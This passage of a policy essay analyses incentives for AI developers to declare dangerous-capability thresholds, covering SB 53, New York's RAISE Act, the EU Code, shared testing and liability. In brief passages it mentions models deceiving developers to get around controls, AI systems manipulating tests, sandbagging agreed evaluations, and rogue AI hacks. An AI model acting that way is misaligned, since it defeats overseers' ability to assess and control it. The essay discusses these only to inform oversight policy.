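### The case against pausing alone

Defenders of competitor clauses reply that an absolute limit may achieve little if only one developer observes it. Suppose the third developer in the table refuses to release its model because the release would raise the risk above 1%. If the fourth follows no rule, the risk still rises to 2%. The refusal has delayed the increase, but it has also taken a careful company out of the market.

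But the refusal has more effect if the other developers do follow the half-point rule. The fourth model would then add a full point, from 1% to 2%, so its developer could not release it until somebody else had taken the smaller step. How much one developer achieves by pausing alone therefore depends on how careful the next developer is and how long it takes for someone to take that smaller step.

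Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts part of the reply. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also argues that a leading company can raise standards at the others. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition can spread careful behaviour as well as careless behaviour. The evidence is his own recollection, though, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

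The reply assumes that rivals would continue if one developer paused, that the pause would set that developer back significantly, and that the world is safer with that developer in the lead. The third assumption is the weakest, because every company can make it about itself. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each continued because it believed the other two were less careful, at least two of them would be wrong.

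Events in late 2026 are also a reason not to treat the first two assumptions as certain. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and moved more than 100 technical staff to projects such as alignment. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, and wants other companies to follow its example.

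Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). But one day's trading is weak evidence of whether Anthropic will lose customers, and six weeks is a short delay.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of an OpenAI post, reports that OpenAI, too, stopped training and testing its strongest models while it worked on safety and security. OpenAI said this put it at a competitive disadvantage, and argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind.

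Neither company has shown that it could sustain a year-long pause, but both found that they could stop for a while without a guarantee from everyone else. A developer that cites its rivals as a reason not to pause should say how long a delay it considered and what it expected to lose, because a short pause is very different from an indefinite one.

### Declaring regardless of rivals

One compromise is to require a developer to declare that its model has reached a threshold regardless of what rivals have released, but let it argue about which safeguards still make sense given those releases. Anthropic's current policy comes close to this. OpenAI's clause is compatible with it, since the clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements but not its ratings.

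The arrangement should make it easier for a developer to be honest. In the earlier calculation, a developer with silent rivals would declare only if its chance of exposure was above 0.30. If careless rivals freed it from adding any safeguards, it would declare at any chance above (0 + 3 − 2)/20, or 0.05.

That is too optimistic, because "our model is dangerous and we are releasing it anyway" is a much worse announcement than "our model is dangerous and we have protected it". If declaring lost the developer 2 in trust instead of gaining it 2, the figure would go back up to (0 + 3 + 2)/20, or 0.25, and most of the benefit would be gone. The compromise protects honesty best when the developer still has to keep reasonable safeguards, as Anthropic has promised to do for its lower biological threshold.

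Such a rule also gives a developer a reason to exaggerate how dangerous its rivals are, since it can take fewer precautions if they are. Exaggerating is easy when those rivals publish nothing. OpenAI promises to confirm rigorously that the risks have changed, which addresses the problem in principle. Anthropic must publish its comparison with competitors but can redact parts of it, and its policy sets no standard of proof for its claims about them.

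Anthropic's November finding on automated research is the closest thing to a test of this compromise. Under the 2026 policy, that threshold brings duties such as closer monitoring of Anthropic's own AI development and reports with outside review, but no automatic pause. Anthropic declared the threshold before it strictly had to, without waiting for evidence from current models, as one would expect if the compromise works. But the declaration appeared in a share filing, where leaving out a known risk can bring lawsuits from investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website. Fear of those lawsuits may therefore explain Anthropic's openness better than the policy change does.

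Even an unconditional duty leaves room for judgement about when a threshold has been met. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI progress had sped up by less than the factor of two at which its threshold applies. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the figures in the private version of the report that the factor was 1.97, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed". Anthropic's statement was accurate on METR's figure, but readers of the public report could not have known how close that figure was to two.

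## Laws that require every developer to disclose

A developer that fears losing business by declaring alone would have less to fear if the law made its rivals declare too. The European Union has imposed disclosure duties on developers of the most capable models since August 2025, and California since January 2026. New York's duties begin in January 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as a third state with such a law, and describes all three state laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

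These laws cannot explain the first declarations. Anthropic and OpenAI made theirs before any of the duties applied, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August 2025, the day before the European duties began.

### What the laws require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow a safety framework. Before or when they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

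SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. One way a model could contribute is by giving "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition excludes risk from information that the public can already get from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot dismiss a danger by arguing that its model adds no marginal risk because a rival's chatbot gives the same answers.

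According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley, the governor signed the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 after negotiating an amendment, which became law in March 2026. The amended text differs from the original bill and closely copies California's law, with a few stricter terms. A developer must describe its framework "in detail", and a new state office can make rules and consider further reporting requirements. Large developers must also file a statement with the office, which will publish a list of those that have filed, so outsiders will be able to see which have not.

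The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models* (2026), a model falls into this category if it reaches 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, or if the EU's AI Office decides that it poses such a risk anyway. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a Safety and Security chapter for these developers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, so a developer that doesn't follow the Code still has to comply with the Act some other way.

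The public sees less under the European rules. A developer that follows the Code gives its framework and model reports to the AI Office. It publishes only summaries, and only "when needed to reduce risks", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties apply from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
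| Models | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations, or chosen by the AI Office |
| Companies with the main duties | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Any provider of such a model |
| Who sets the capability threshold | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| What the public sees | Framework and summary of results | The same, with a more detailed framework | Summaries, when needed |
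| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Depends on severity; 2 days if critical infrastructure is affected |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European penalty is the one in the Act as adopted, which let the Commission start imposing fines in August 2026.

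### Why a vague framework is safer for the developer

All three laws require a developer to follow and report on its own framework, but they leave the capability threshold to the developer. SB 53 requires a developer to describe only how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" that it uses itself, and New York copied the phrase.

The Code is more demanding. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template in which developers define tiers for each risk, including at least one beyond what their current models can do. They also describe the safeguards for each tier and estimate when they will reach the next one. But METR notes that the Code does not prescribe the tiers' definitions.

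Suppose two companies release equally capable models. Company A's framework requires stronger safeguards if a model gives novices meaningful help with a known biological weapon. Company B promises in its framework to weigh all the evidence and release a model only if the risk is acceptable. If tests suggest that both models could help novices, A has to report that its model may have reached the threshold. B can report that it assessed its model and found the risk acceptable. Both companies have complied with SB 53, although B hasn't declared that its model may have reached a dangerous-capability threshold.

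The penalties also favour B. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, and outsiders can more easily prove that a developer broke a precise promise. The accusation that OpenAI broke the law with GPT-5.3-Codex depended on OpenAI's own rating of the model as High. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions, and noted that it "remains legally unclear" what would count as violating a framework. A cautious lawyer would have good reason to recommend such phrases.

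The fines are also too small to change the earlier calculation much. In that calculation, a developer with silent rivals declared only if its chance of exposure was above 6/20, or 0.30, with losses measured as percentages of annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $500 million, California's maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of revenue, which raises the loss from 20 to 20.2 and lowers the required chance only to 0.297. The European maximum of 3% would lower it to 6/23, or 0.26. The fines would have even these small effects only if the developer's silence were a violation, and B's silence probably would not be.

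Two other parts of SB 53 may matter more because they do not depend on the framework's wording. One bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. B could not lawfully say that its model gives no meaningful help with weapons if its own tests showed the opposite. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and it does not require B to disclose anything.

The other protects employees who assess or manage serious risks. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, the company cannot legally retaliate against them for telling the attorney general. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. These protections raise the chance that someone will expose a developer that hides alarming results, even if its framework has no threshold.

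SpaceXAI's reports show how hard it is to tell whether a developer has complied. SB 53 requires developers to publish the summary of results by the time of release. SpaceXAI dated its Grok 4.5 model card six days after the launch, though it may have published the information elsewhere first. The company also claimed that Grok 4.6 scored below thresholds that are missing from its published framework. This claim might break the ban on misleading statements, or it might be an honest mistake about what the published framework contains.

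California's legislators considered stricter terms than they passed. The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) required developers to describe their testing "in specific detail". They also required a yearly independent audit, starting in 2030, of whether each developer had substantially followed its own rules. The final law has neither provision.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) makes a reasonable case for the flexible version, arguing that AI changes so quickly that early rules could entrench bad policy, and that the companies hold much of the expertise. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, and says California still has to settle how detailed frameworks should be. Anthropic endorsed the law partly because it left developers free to choose how to implement their safety measures. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for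 Responsible Innovation, objects that companies that might benefit from weak oversight should not write their own rules.

Flexibility is easier to justify for tests and safeguards, which soon go out of date, than for thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta already describe much the same biological danger in their frameworks, so a common definition would require little new science. California has no plan to write one. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page describes a review due by January 2027, but the review covers only which models and companies the law should apply to.

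### When a model is "similarly safe or safer"

The Code relaxes several duties for a model that is as safe as one that has already been through the Code's process. Under METR's template, the developer of such a model can skip outside evaluation and the full reassessment that its best models otherwise need every six months. The developer does not have to publish summaries for the model either.

A developer might use this exemption to avoid scrutiny by pointing to a rival's release. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the developer must show that its model is similarly safe to "another model" that already complies with the Code, partly by comparing benchmark results. The article's description does not limit the comparison to the developer's own models. But in practice, a developer would struggle to compare its safeguards with those of a rival's closed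 model, and a model that had never been through the Code's process would not qualify as the comparison. The exemption is most useful for a developer's own successive models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cites it as one reason not to update a model report.

The exemption is also a poor way to deny that a new model has reached a threshold, because if the earlier model was at a dangerous tier, a new one that is about as capable presumably is too. The public might not find out, since the developer can skip the summary.

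Rivals' releases affect a developer's duties more directly under the Code's security rules. According to METR, a developer doesn't have to protect a model's weights if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But it also means that one company's open-weight release can end another company's duty to protect its weights, however dangerous either model is. The leading developers still have this duty as long as their models are more capable than the open ones.

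### Who signed the Code

AI for Less Suffering, a site that reproduces the Commission's list, names Google, Microsoft, Mistral, IBM, Cohere and OpenAI among the signatories. Anthropic also signed, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer.

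Signing the Code has been a poor guide to which developers make threshold declarations. xAI accepted the Code's safety chapter but has made no declaration, while Meta rejected the Code and made one nine months later.

### What changed in the companies' documents

OpenAI responded to the new laws by publishing a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. It is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the Code. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework to describe its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also kept its Responsible Scaling Policy when it published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025.

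OpenAI's legal document contains thresholds. Its second tier for biological and chemical weapons uses the same definition as High in the Preparedness Framework, except that the legal document sets the minimum harm at about 50 deaths instead of thousands. OpenAI also writes there that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had. That statement does not commit the company to keep doing so.

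The document is less specific about safeguards: OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations but does not list what each tier requires. SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its official framework, which for OpenAI is now this document. A watchdog that accused OpenAI of skipping a safeguard required only by the Preparedness Framework would therefore probably have a weaker legal case than before. But the document has no competitor clause, so OpenAI could not easily use a rival's release to excuse a breach of it.

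xAI took much of the vocabulary of its June 2026 framework from the Code. It covers the Code's four main risks, including "harmful manipulation", and sets out a "systemic risk acceptance determination". Two of its sentences about accepting risk are identical to sentences in OpenAI's framework of a month earlier. In one of them, each company says that it will "review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI's tiers appear in tables on the following pages, but xAI published no tiers at all.

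xAI may have copied the sentence without the definitions it depended on, or both companies may have used a common source. It left out OpenAI's next sentence, about models for which OpenAI could not rule out a threshold. xAI may have given the AI Office a fuller version with tiers in it. If so, the law has informed the regulator without informing the public.

### Why Meta changed course

Meta published no biological test scores or risk rating for Llama 4 in April 2025. A year later it published both for Muse Spark, rating the model high risk before safeguards. SB 53 had taken effect in between. The law is a plausible reason why Meta published the results, because it requires large developers to summarise their assessments at release.

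Legal pressure alone does not explain Meta's rating. Meta wrote its own definition of high risk and could have kept a vaguer one. xAI was subject to the same law in the same month and had a model with a similar VCT score, but it made no declaration.

The evidence that capability led to Meta's declaration is stronger. Muse Spark scored almost twice as high as Llama 4 Maverick on the VCT and did well on Meta's bottleneck tasks, and Meta could accept a high rating because it kept the model closed. Meta may also have been concerned for its reputation, since all its main American rivals except xAI had made declarations by then, but there is no direct evidence of this. Most likely, a more capable model gave Meta a result to declare, and the law made it harder to leave that result out.

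### Chinese developers and downloaded models

The compute thresholds can miss dangerous models that were cheap to train. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations for each active parameter and each token, or piece of text, in the training data. DeepSeek reported that V3, the base model for R1, has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

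R1's training compute was a third of the European threshold and about a thirtieth of the American one, yet the model outscored expert virologists on the VCT. The AI Office could still have decided that R1 posed a systemic risk, but California has no such power. Newer Chinese models are larger, and some may exceed one or both thresholds.

Laws in the United States may fail to reach a developer because of its size or location. A small laboratory may fall below the $500 million revenue threshold, although a company such as Alibaba is far above it. New York's law applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state. SB 53 has no such clause, but California would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or property there.

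The European rules formally apply more widely. They cover anyone who offers a model on the EU market "regardless of provider location", according to the AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Open-weight developers get some exemptions, but the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* states that these do not extend to models with systemic risk.

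The American laws do not exempt open-weight models either. California and New York both define deployment to include letting others copy or modify a model. But the laws impose duties only on the company that trained the model. An American firm that downloads a Chinese model, fine-tunes it cheaply and sells access would probably not have to file a report, because it has not itself used enough computing power to count as a frontier developer.

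Incident reporting is also weaker for downloaded models. The original developer cannot see what people do with the copies, so it may never learn of incidents it would have to report. A developer that keeps its model closed can search its logs, so it finds more incidents that it has to disclose.

### Enforcement and federal override

California has not announced any penalty under SB 53 over a capability threshold. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation in its lawsuit against OpenAI, announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). That is far below SB 53's maximum, which suggests that the state is relying mainly on other laws.

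Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, and that the law's author, Scott Wiener, considers this a mistake. Most incidents that developers must report under the law involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining category covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A serious break-in that hurts nobody can therefore fall outside the law. This weakens the argument that developers can safely stay vague because regulators will hear about any real danger.

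The state laws could also be short-lived. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that sought to take control of AI regulation from the states. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act just over a week later, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). An executive order alone cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override state laws, and SB 53 gives way to federal law by its own terms.

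The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal for a federal law that would adopt the main provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then prevent states from making their own. Such a law would put developers across the country under the same duties. If it copied the existing provisions on thresholds, developers could all keep choosing their own thresholds, and New York could no longer use its rule-making power to require more.

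## Shared tests, penalties and protection for developers that declare

Current laws let each developer define its own threshold and judge its own model against it. Proposals that go further would change one or more terms in the condition under which a developer gains by declaring, pL > s + d − b. With the illustrative values used earlier (trust gained b = 2, safeguards s = 5, lost sales d = 3, loss from exposure L = 20), a developer whose rivals do not declare will declare only if it estimates the chance of exposure, p, to be above 0.30.

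### One tester for every developer

The most direct remedy is to have someone other than the developer assess whether a model has dangerous capabilities. A public body, or auditors following its rules, would run the same tests on every model above a certain level of general ability and publish whether each had reached a common threshold.

This would raise p, since a silent developer could no longer expect its model's abilities to stay unknown. It would also lower d, because customers could not avoid a finding by switching to an equally capable model without one. If the tester caught 80% of the models that were over the threshold, declaring would be the better choice whenever L exceeded 6/0.8, or 7.5. Reliable testing can therefore greatly reduce the need for heavy penalties.

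Anthropic writes in its July 2026 policy that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. It also wants countries to agree on standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom.

The companies already agree on what to test for in biology. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the thresholds of six member companies as of May 2025. It found that the thresholds differ only slightly, but that the companies have not agreed on how much help from a model is "significant" or what baseline to compare it with. A common tester would have to settle both, and any fixed baseline it chose might become outdated.

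CAISI and the British AI Security Institute, two government bodies that already test models without waiting for a declaration, could do some of this work. But their published assessments of Chinese models barely cover biology, and their findings don't oblige developers to do anything.

The US government finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published it. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) describes a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism of how little they reveal about their tests.

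Secret testing would barely change a developer's incentives, because customers and journalists cannot respond to findings they never see. Exposure would become more likely only if officials acted on what they learned. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should have verifiable evidence for AI's high-stakes outputs rather than accept them purely out of faith in institutions. The same standard should apply to the institutions that test AI. They could publish their methods and conclusions but withhold the test questions, since publishing those would help attackers and let developers train for the test.

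Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed stronger powers in November 2026. His outline for a federal law is based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and "pacing the frontier". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the audits would be independent and that a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. The government could also block training or releases.

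Amodei wants embedded evaluators to have access like that of employees, which could let them see tests that the developer ran but never published. Ordinary outside testing misses these. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily.

The power to block a release could discourage developers from hiding dangerous abilities if officials use it against those that do. But if officials intervene mainly in response to declarations, it could also discourage developers from declaring. To avoid this, officials should block a release because its safeguards are inadequate, whether the developer or someone else discovered the dangerous ability.

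In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison between outside monitors and bank regulators. He argues that bank regulators are effective because serious government penalties back them up. In the payoff condition, a monitor without legal powers can raise p but has little effect on L. Raising p still has some value. METR could not punish Anthropic, for example, but it could tell the public that Anthropic's published report understated how much AI progress had sped up.

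Monitors also need to be independent of the companies they monitor. Anthropic's policy rules out outside reviewers with a financial interest in the company, and Anthropic warns against using teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on it and similar companies. It concedes that no well-established organisations do this kind of review. Anthropic also warns that AI systems may get better at detecting and manipulating tests, so even an independent tester could be wrong.

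Any such law will take time. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move slowly. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation in Congress has largely stalled. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and may pass a bill, but the White House may resist it.

### Treating similar models alike

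A government that cannot test every model thoroughly could adopt a rule that treats a model as declared if it matches a declared model on agreed tests, unless its developer shows otherwise. California, New York and the EU have no such rule. The EU's Code of Practice uses similar reasoning to relax duties, rather than add them, for a model that is as safe as one already assessed.

Such a presumption would make silence much less useful, because the finding would apply even to developers without a threshold of their own. A developer would also no longer benefit from skipping the expensive study that might produce bad news, because without it the developer could not rebut the presumption.

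Grok 4 shows how the rule might have worked:

1. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Claude Opus 4 was then the only declared model, so it would have been the reference.
2. An outside tester would have given both models the same virology questions, with refusals and filters switched off. Nobody has published such a comparison.
3. Suppose Opus 4 had scored 45%. xAI's lower August figure for Grok 4 was 60%, give or take about ten points. Even the bottom of that range is above 45%, so the presumption would have applied.
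4. xAI would then have had to accept the finding or present evidence against it, such as a trial showing that Grok 4 gave novices little practical help.

If Opus 4 had scored 55%, the result would have been less clear, and xAI could have argued that its model might really be below the reference. The full virology test would have narrowed the margin to about five points, so a serious rule would have to require the full test.

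xAI had published no novice trial in 2025, so it would have found the presumption hard to rebut. But losing the argument would not have cost it much in safeguards, since it already had filters for biological weapons. The main change would have been a public finding about Grok 4, perhaps with figures on how well the filters worked.

The rule is dangerous because it penalizes high scores on crude tests. According to the Forum's brief, a single evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a biological threshold, and nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough. The brief lists several abilities to examine, including help with acquiring materials, formulating a weapon and releasing it. A model could do very well on a virology exam but be of little use for any of these tasks.

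Suppose 20 of 100 models are over the threshold. A written test flags 90% of those and 40% of the safe models, or 18 dangerous models and 32 safe ones, so only 36% of the flagged models are dangerous. Now suppose the tester also requires a high score on practical tasks before flagging a model, and that 80% of the dangerous models and 20% of the safe ones achieve it, independently of the first result. About 14 dangerous models and 6 safe ones remain, so 69% of the flagged models are dangerous, but the rule now misses nearly 6 of the 20 dangerous models instead of 2. These rates are invented, but whatever the true rates are, adding a required test reduces false alarms at the risk of missing more dangerous models.

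A presumption should have modest consequences. It could require the developer to run further tests, publish a conclusion and explain its safeguards, without stopping the release. This is close to the Forum's view that the shared threshold is mainly meant to inform decisions about further assessments and safeguards.

The declaration about the reference model could also be wrong. Google withdrew its declaration about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think within four months, and any model that the law had treated as dangerous only because it matched Deep Think should then have been cleared too. Each new model should be compared with the original declared model, never with one that was itself presumed dangerous by comparison. If the rule allowed a gap of five points at each step, a chain of four comparisons could cover a model twenty points below the reference.

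Companies would try to exploit the rule. One might train its model to do badly on the agreed tests, which is a good reason to keep some questions private. Removing dangerous material from the training data would also lower the score, but that would be a real improvement. Another company might declare early to burden its rivals. Under the rule, weak evidence about one model would affect a whole industry, so a declaration should count as a reference only after an independent review.

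### Protection for developers that report

A government can encourage honesty by reducing the penalties for developers that disclose, instead of increasing the penalties for silence. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) sets out the standard economic theory. Suppose a factory that breaks a pollution rule has a 30% chance of being caught and would pay a fine of 20. Its expected fine is 0.3 × 20, or 6. If the government charges 5.9 to any factory that reports itself, every violator does better by reporting.

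The offer hardly weakens deterrence, because breaking the rule still costs about 6. Inspectors no longer have to investigate the factories that have confessed, so they can do the same job with less money. Factories that confess also replace an uncertain penalty with a known payment, which benefits them if they dislike risk.

A developer faces a similar choice, except that no government sets how much it loses by declaring. That loss is s + d − b, which was 6 in the example. If the developer puts its chance of exposure at one in five, it loses only 4 on average by staying silent. To get a declaration, a government would have to reduce the loss from declaring, or increase the expected loss from silence, by more than 2.

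Aviation has long had a scheme that protects people who report safety problems. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after misreading the same approach instructions. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

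The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares what it learns.

A pilot who reports to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA later finds a violation. The protection covers only inadvertent violations that involve no crime or accident, and only pilots with no other violation in the previous five years. NASA has received well over a million reports and uses them to issue safety alerts. Nobody can say how many accidents the scheme has prevented. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports about a hazard does not show how common it is.

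The most useful protection for AI developers would limit how their declarations can be used in lawsuits. A legislature could stop plaintiffs from using a promptly made declaration to prove that the developer knew of a danger, while leaving them free to sue over poor safeguards. Under a similar rule in American evidence law, a plaintiff generally cannot cite a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, partly because allowing this could discourage repairs. In the payoff condition, this protection would keep legal exposure from reducing b.

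The drawback is that victims would lose relevant evidence. A narrower version could protect only declarations made before release and accompanied by the test results, so that a company could not declare facts that investigators were about to find just to keep them out of evidence.

The comparison with aviation is imperfect. A pilot gains nothing from misreading a chart, while a developer makes money from the same model whose dangerous capabilities it has to report. Pilots also know when they have made a mistake, but a developer may not know whether its model could help a novice, especially if it has avoided finding out. And aviation reports work because they are confidential, whereas a threshold declaration is meant to inform the public.

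Confidential reporting would be better for near misses, such as a jailbreak that the developer caught in time. It might also suit unreleased models, since a developer could warn the government without revealing its progress to rivals, and then publish the finding when it releases the model.

### Liability, insurance and government purchasing

Lawsuits already make some kinds of silence costly for developers, and Amodei wants to keep such lawsuits possible. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as arguing that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, and that complying with an AI law should not protect them. Amodei also argues that liability alone would not be enough, and Mowshowitz agrees because "the incentives do not line up".

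One reason they do not is that a company cannot pay more than it has. If a developer worth $100 billion contributed to an epidemic that did $1 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most a tenth of that damage. The victims would also have to prove that the model made a difference, which would be hard if the attacker had used several models and library sources.

A legislature could keep liability from discouraging declarations by shifting the burden of proof to developers that publish no finding. Those developers would have to prove that they took reasonable care, whereas plaintiffs suing a developer that had published a finding would have to prove that it was careless. That would raise L for silent developers without raising the cost of declaring. A court could also treat failure to run standard tests as careless in itself, so that developers would no longer benefit from not knowing what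 the tests would show.

Compulsory insurance could make developers pay every year for the risk of a remote catastrophe. An insurer would want test results before covering a developer against catastrophic harm, and would charge more if there were none. A 1957 law requires American nuclear operators to carry insurance, but it also limits their total liability, so the public would bear the costs above that limit in the worst accident. AI insurers would find risk harder to price, because no one has claims data on epidemics started with a chatbot's help. They might base premiums more on a company's reputation than on its risk, or exclude catastrophic harm altogether.

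Government purchasing is the easiest of these tools to set up, since an agency can question its suppliers without regulating anyone else. It could buy only models whose developers state either whether the model reached a threshold or that they cannot rule it out. The agency would have to accept "reached, with adequate safeguards" as readily as "not reached", or it would penalise developers for reporting that a model had reached a threshold.

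Insurance and purchasing add a cost, k, for a developer that doesn't declare, even if it is never exposed. A developer then gains by declaring when pL + k > s + d − b. The table uses the earlier values; k = 2 and the doubling of L are illustrative.

| Change | Calculation | Declaring pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6/20 | 0.30 |
| Silence costs 2 in lost contracts or higher premiums | 4/20 | 0.20 |
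| Liability doubles the loss from exposure | 6/40 | 0.15 |
| Rivals receive findings too, so d = 0 | 3/20 | 0.15 |
| All three | 1/40 | 0.025 |

No single measure has to be severe if several work together. But the combination is fragile because it relies on the government using its buying power to reward disclosure. In its dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, the Pentagon used that power to demand fewer restrictions on a model. An agency that mainly wants capable and permissive models may prefer a supplier that has declared nothing.

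### Models that anyone can download

Filters, user bans and orders to withdraw a product do not affect copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A regulator can examine or block such a model before release, but after release, a finding that the model is dangerous can only serve as a warning.

SecureBio's BioTIER test includes 398 prompts that a model should refuse when they come from the general public. Of the 52 models tested, the most cautious refused almost all of these prompts, but the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. SecureBio estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead in capability, and concludes that even the most robust safeguards on them offer little practical security if capable, permissive open models are freely available.

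Four months could still be useful, because a declaration about a closed model warns governments that a downloadable model with similar abilities may arrive soon. That gives them a little time to prepare, for instance by improving the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Anthropic plans something similar for its threshold on novel weapons. It promises to identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and recommend ways for policymakers to detect and respond to them early.

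Rules for hosting platforms would cover some open models. A government could require sites such as Hugging Face to post a large model only if its developer had published test results and a finding. It could also give companies that sell access to open models the same duties as companies that trained their own. An American firm selling access to a Chinese model would then be covered. Powerful models need expensive hardware, so most people use them through a hosted service, and filters there would protect against many casual attempts at misuse.

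Hosting rules would slow the spread of a dangerous model but not stop it, because a determined attacker could get the file from a foreign site or another user and rent computers to run it. The rules might also push honest researchers towards platforms that have none. Testing the model before the first copy leaves the developer is far more effective, but it requires the developer's own government to take part.

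For the strongest open models, that government is usually China's. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls, and he notes that the White House has already taken steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline between the two countries. According to VandeHei and Allen, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact requiring that humans always control AI.

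A hotline for incidents would commit the two governments to much less than agreed tests before release would. But a narrow agreement on biological weapons may be easier to reach than a general one, because an epidemic would also harm the country whose model had helped to start it. Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework already describes red and yellow lines for such risks, so the two sides would not have to invent terms from scratch. A harder problem is that either government might refuse to show the other the evidence about its best models.

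### Whether the rules would protect large companies

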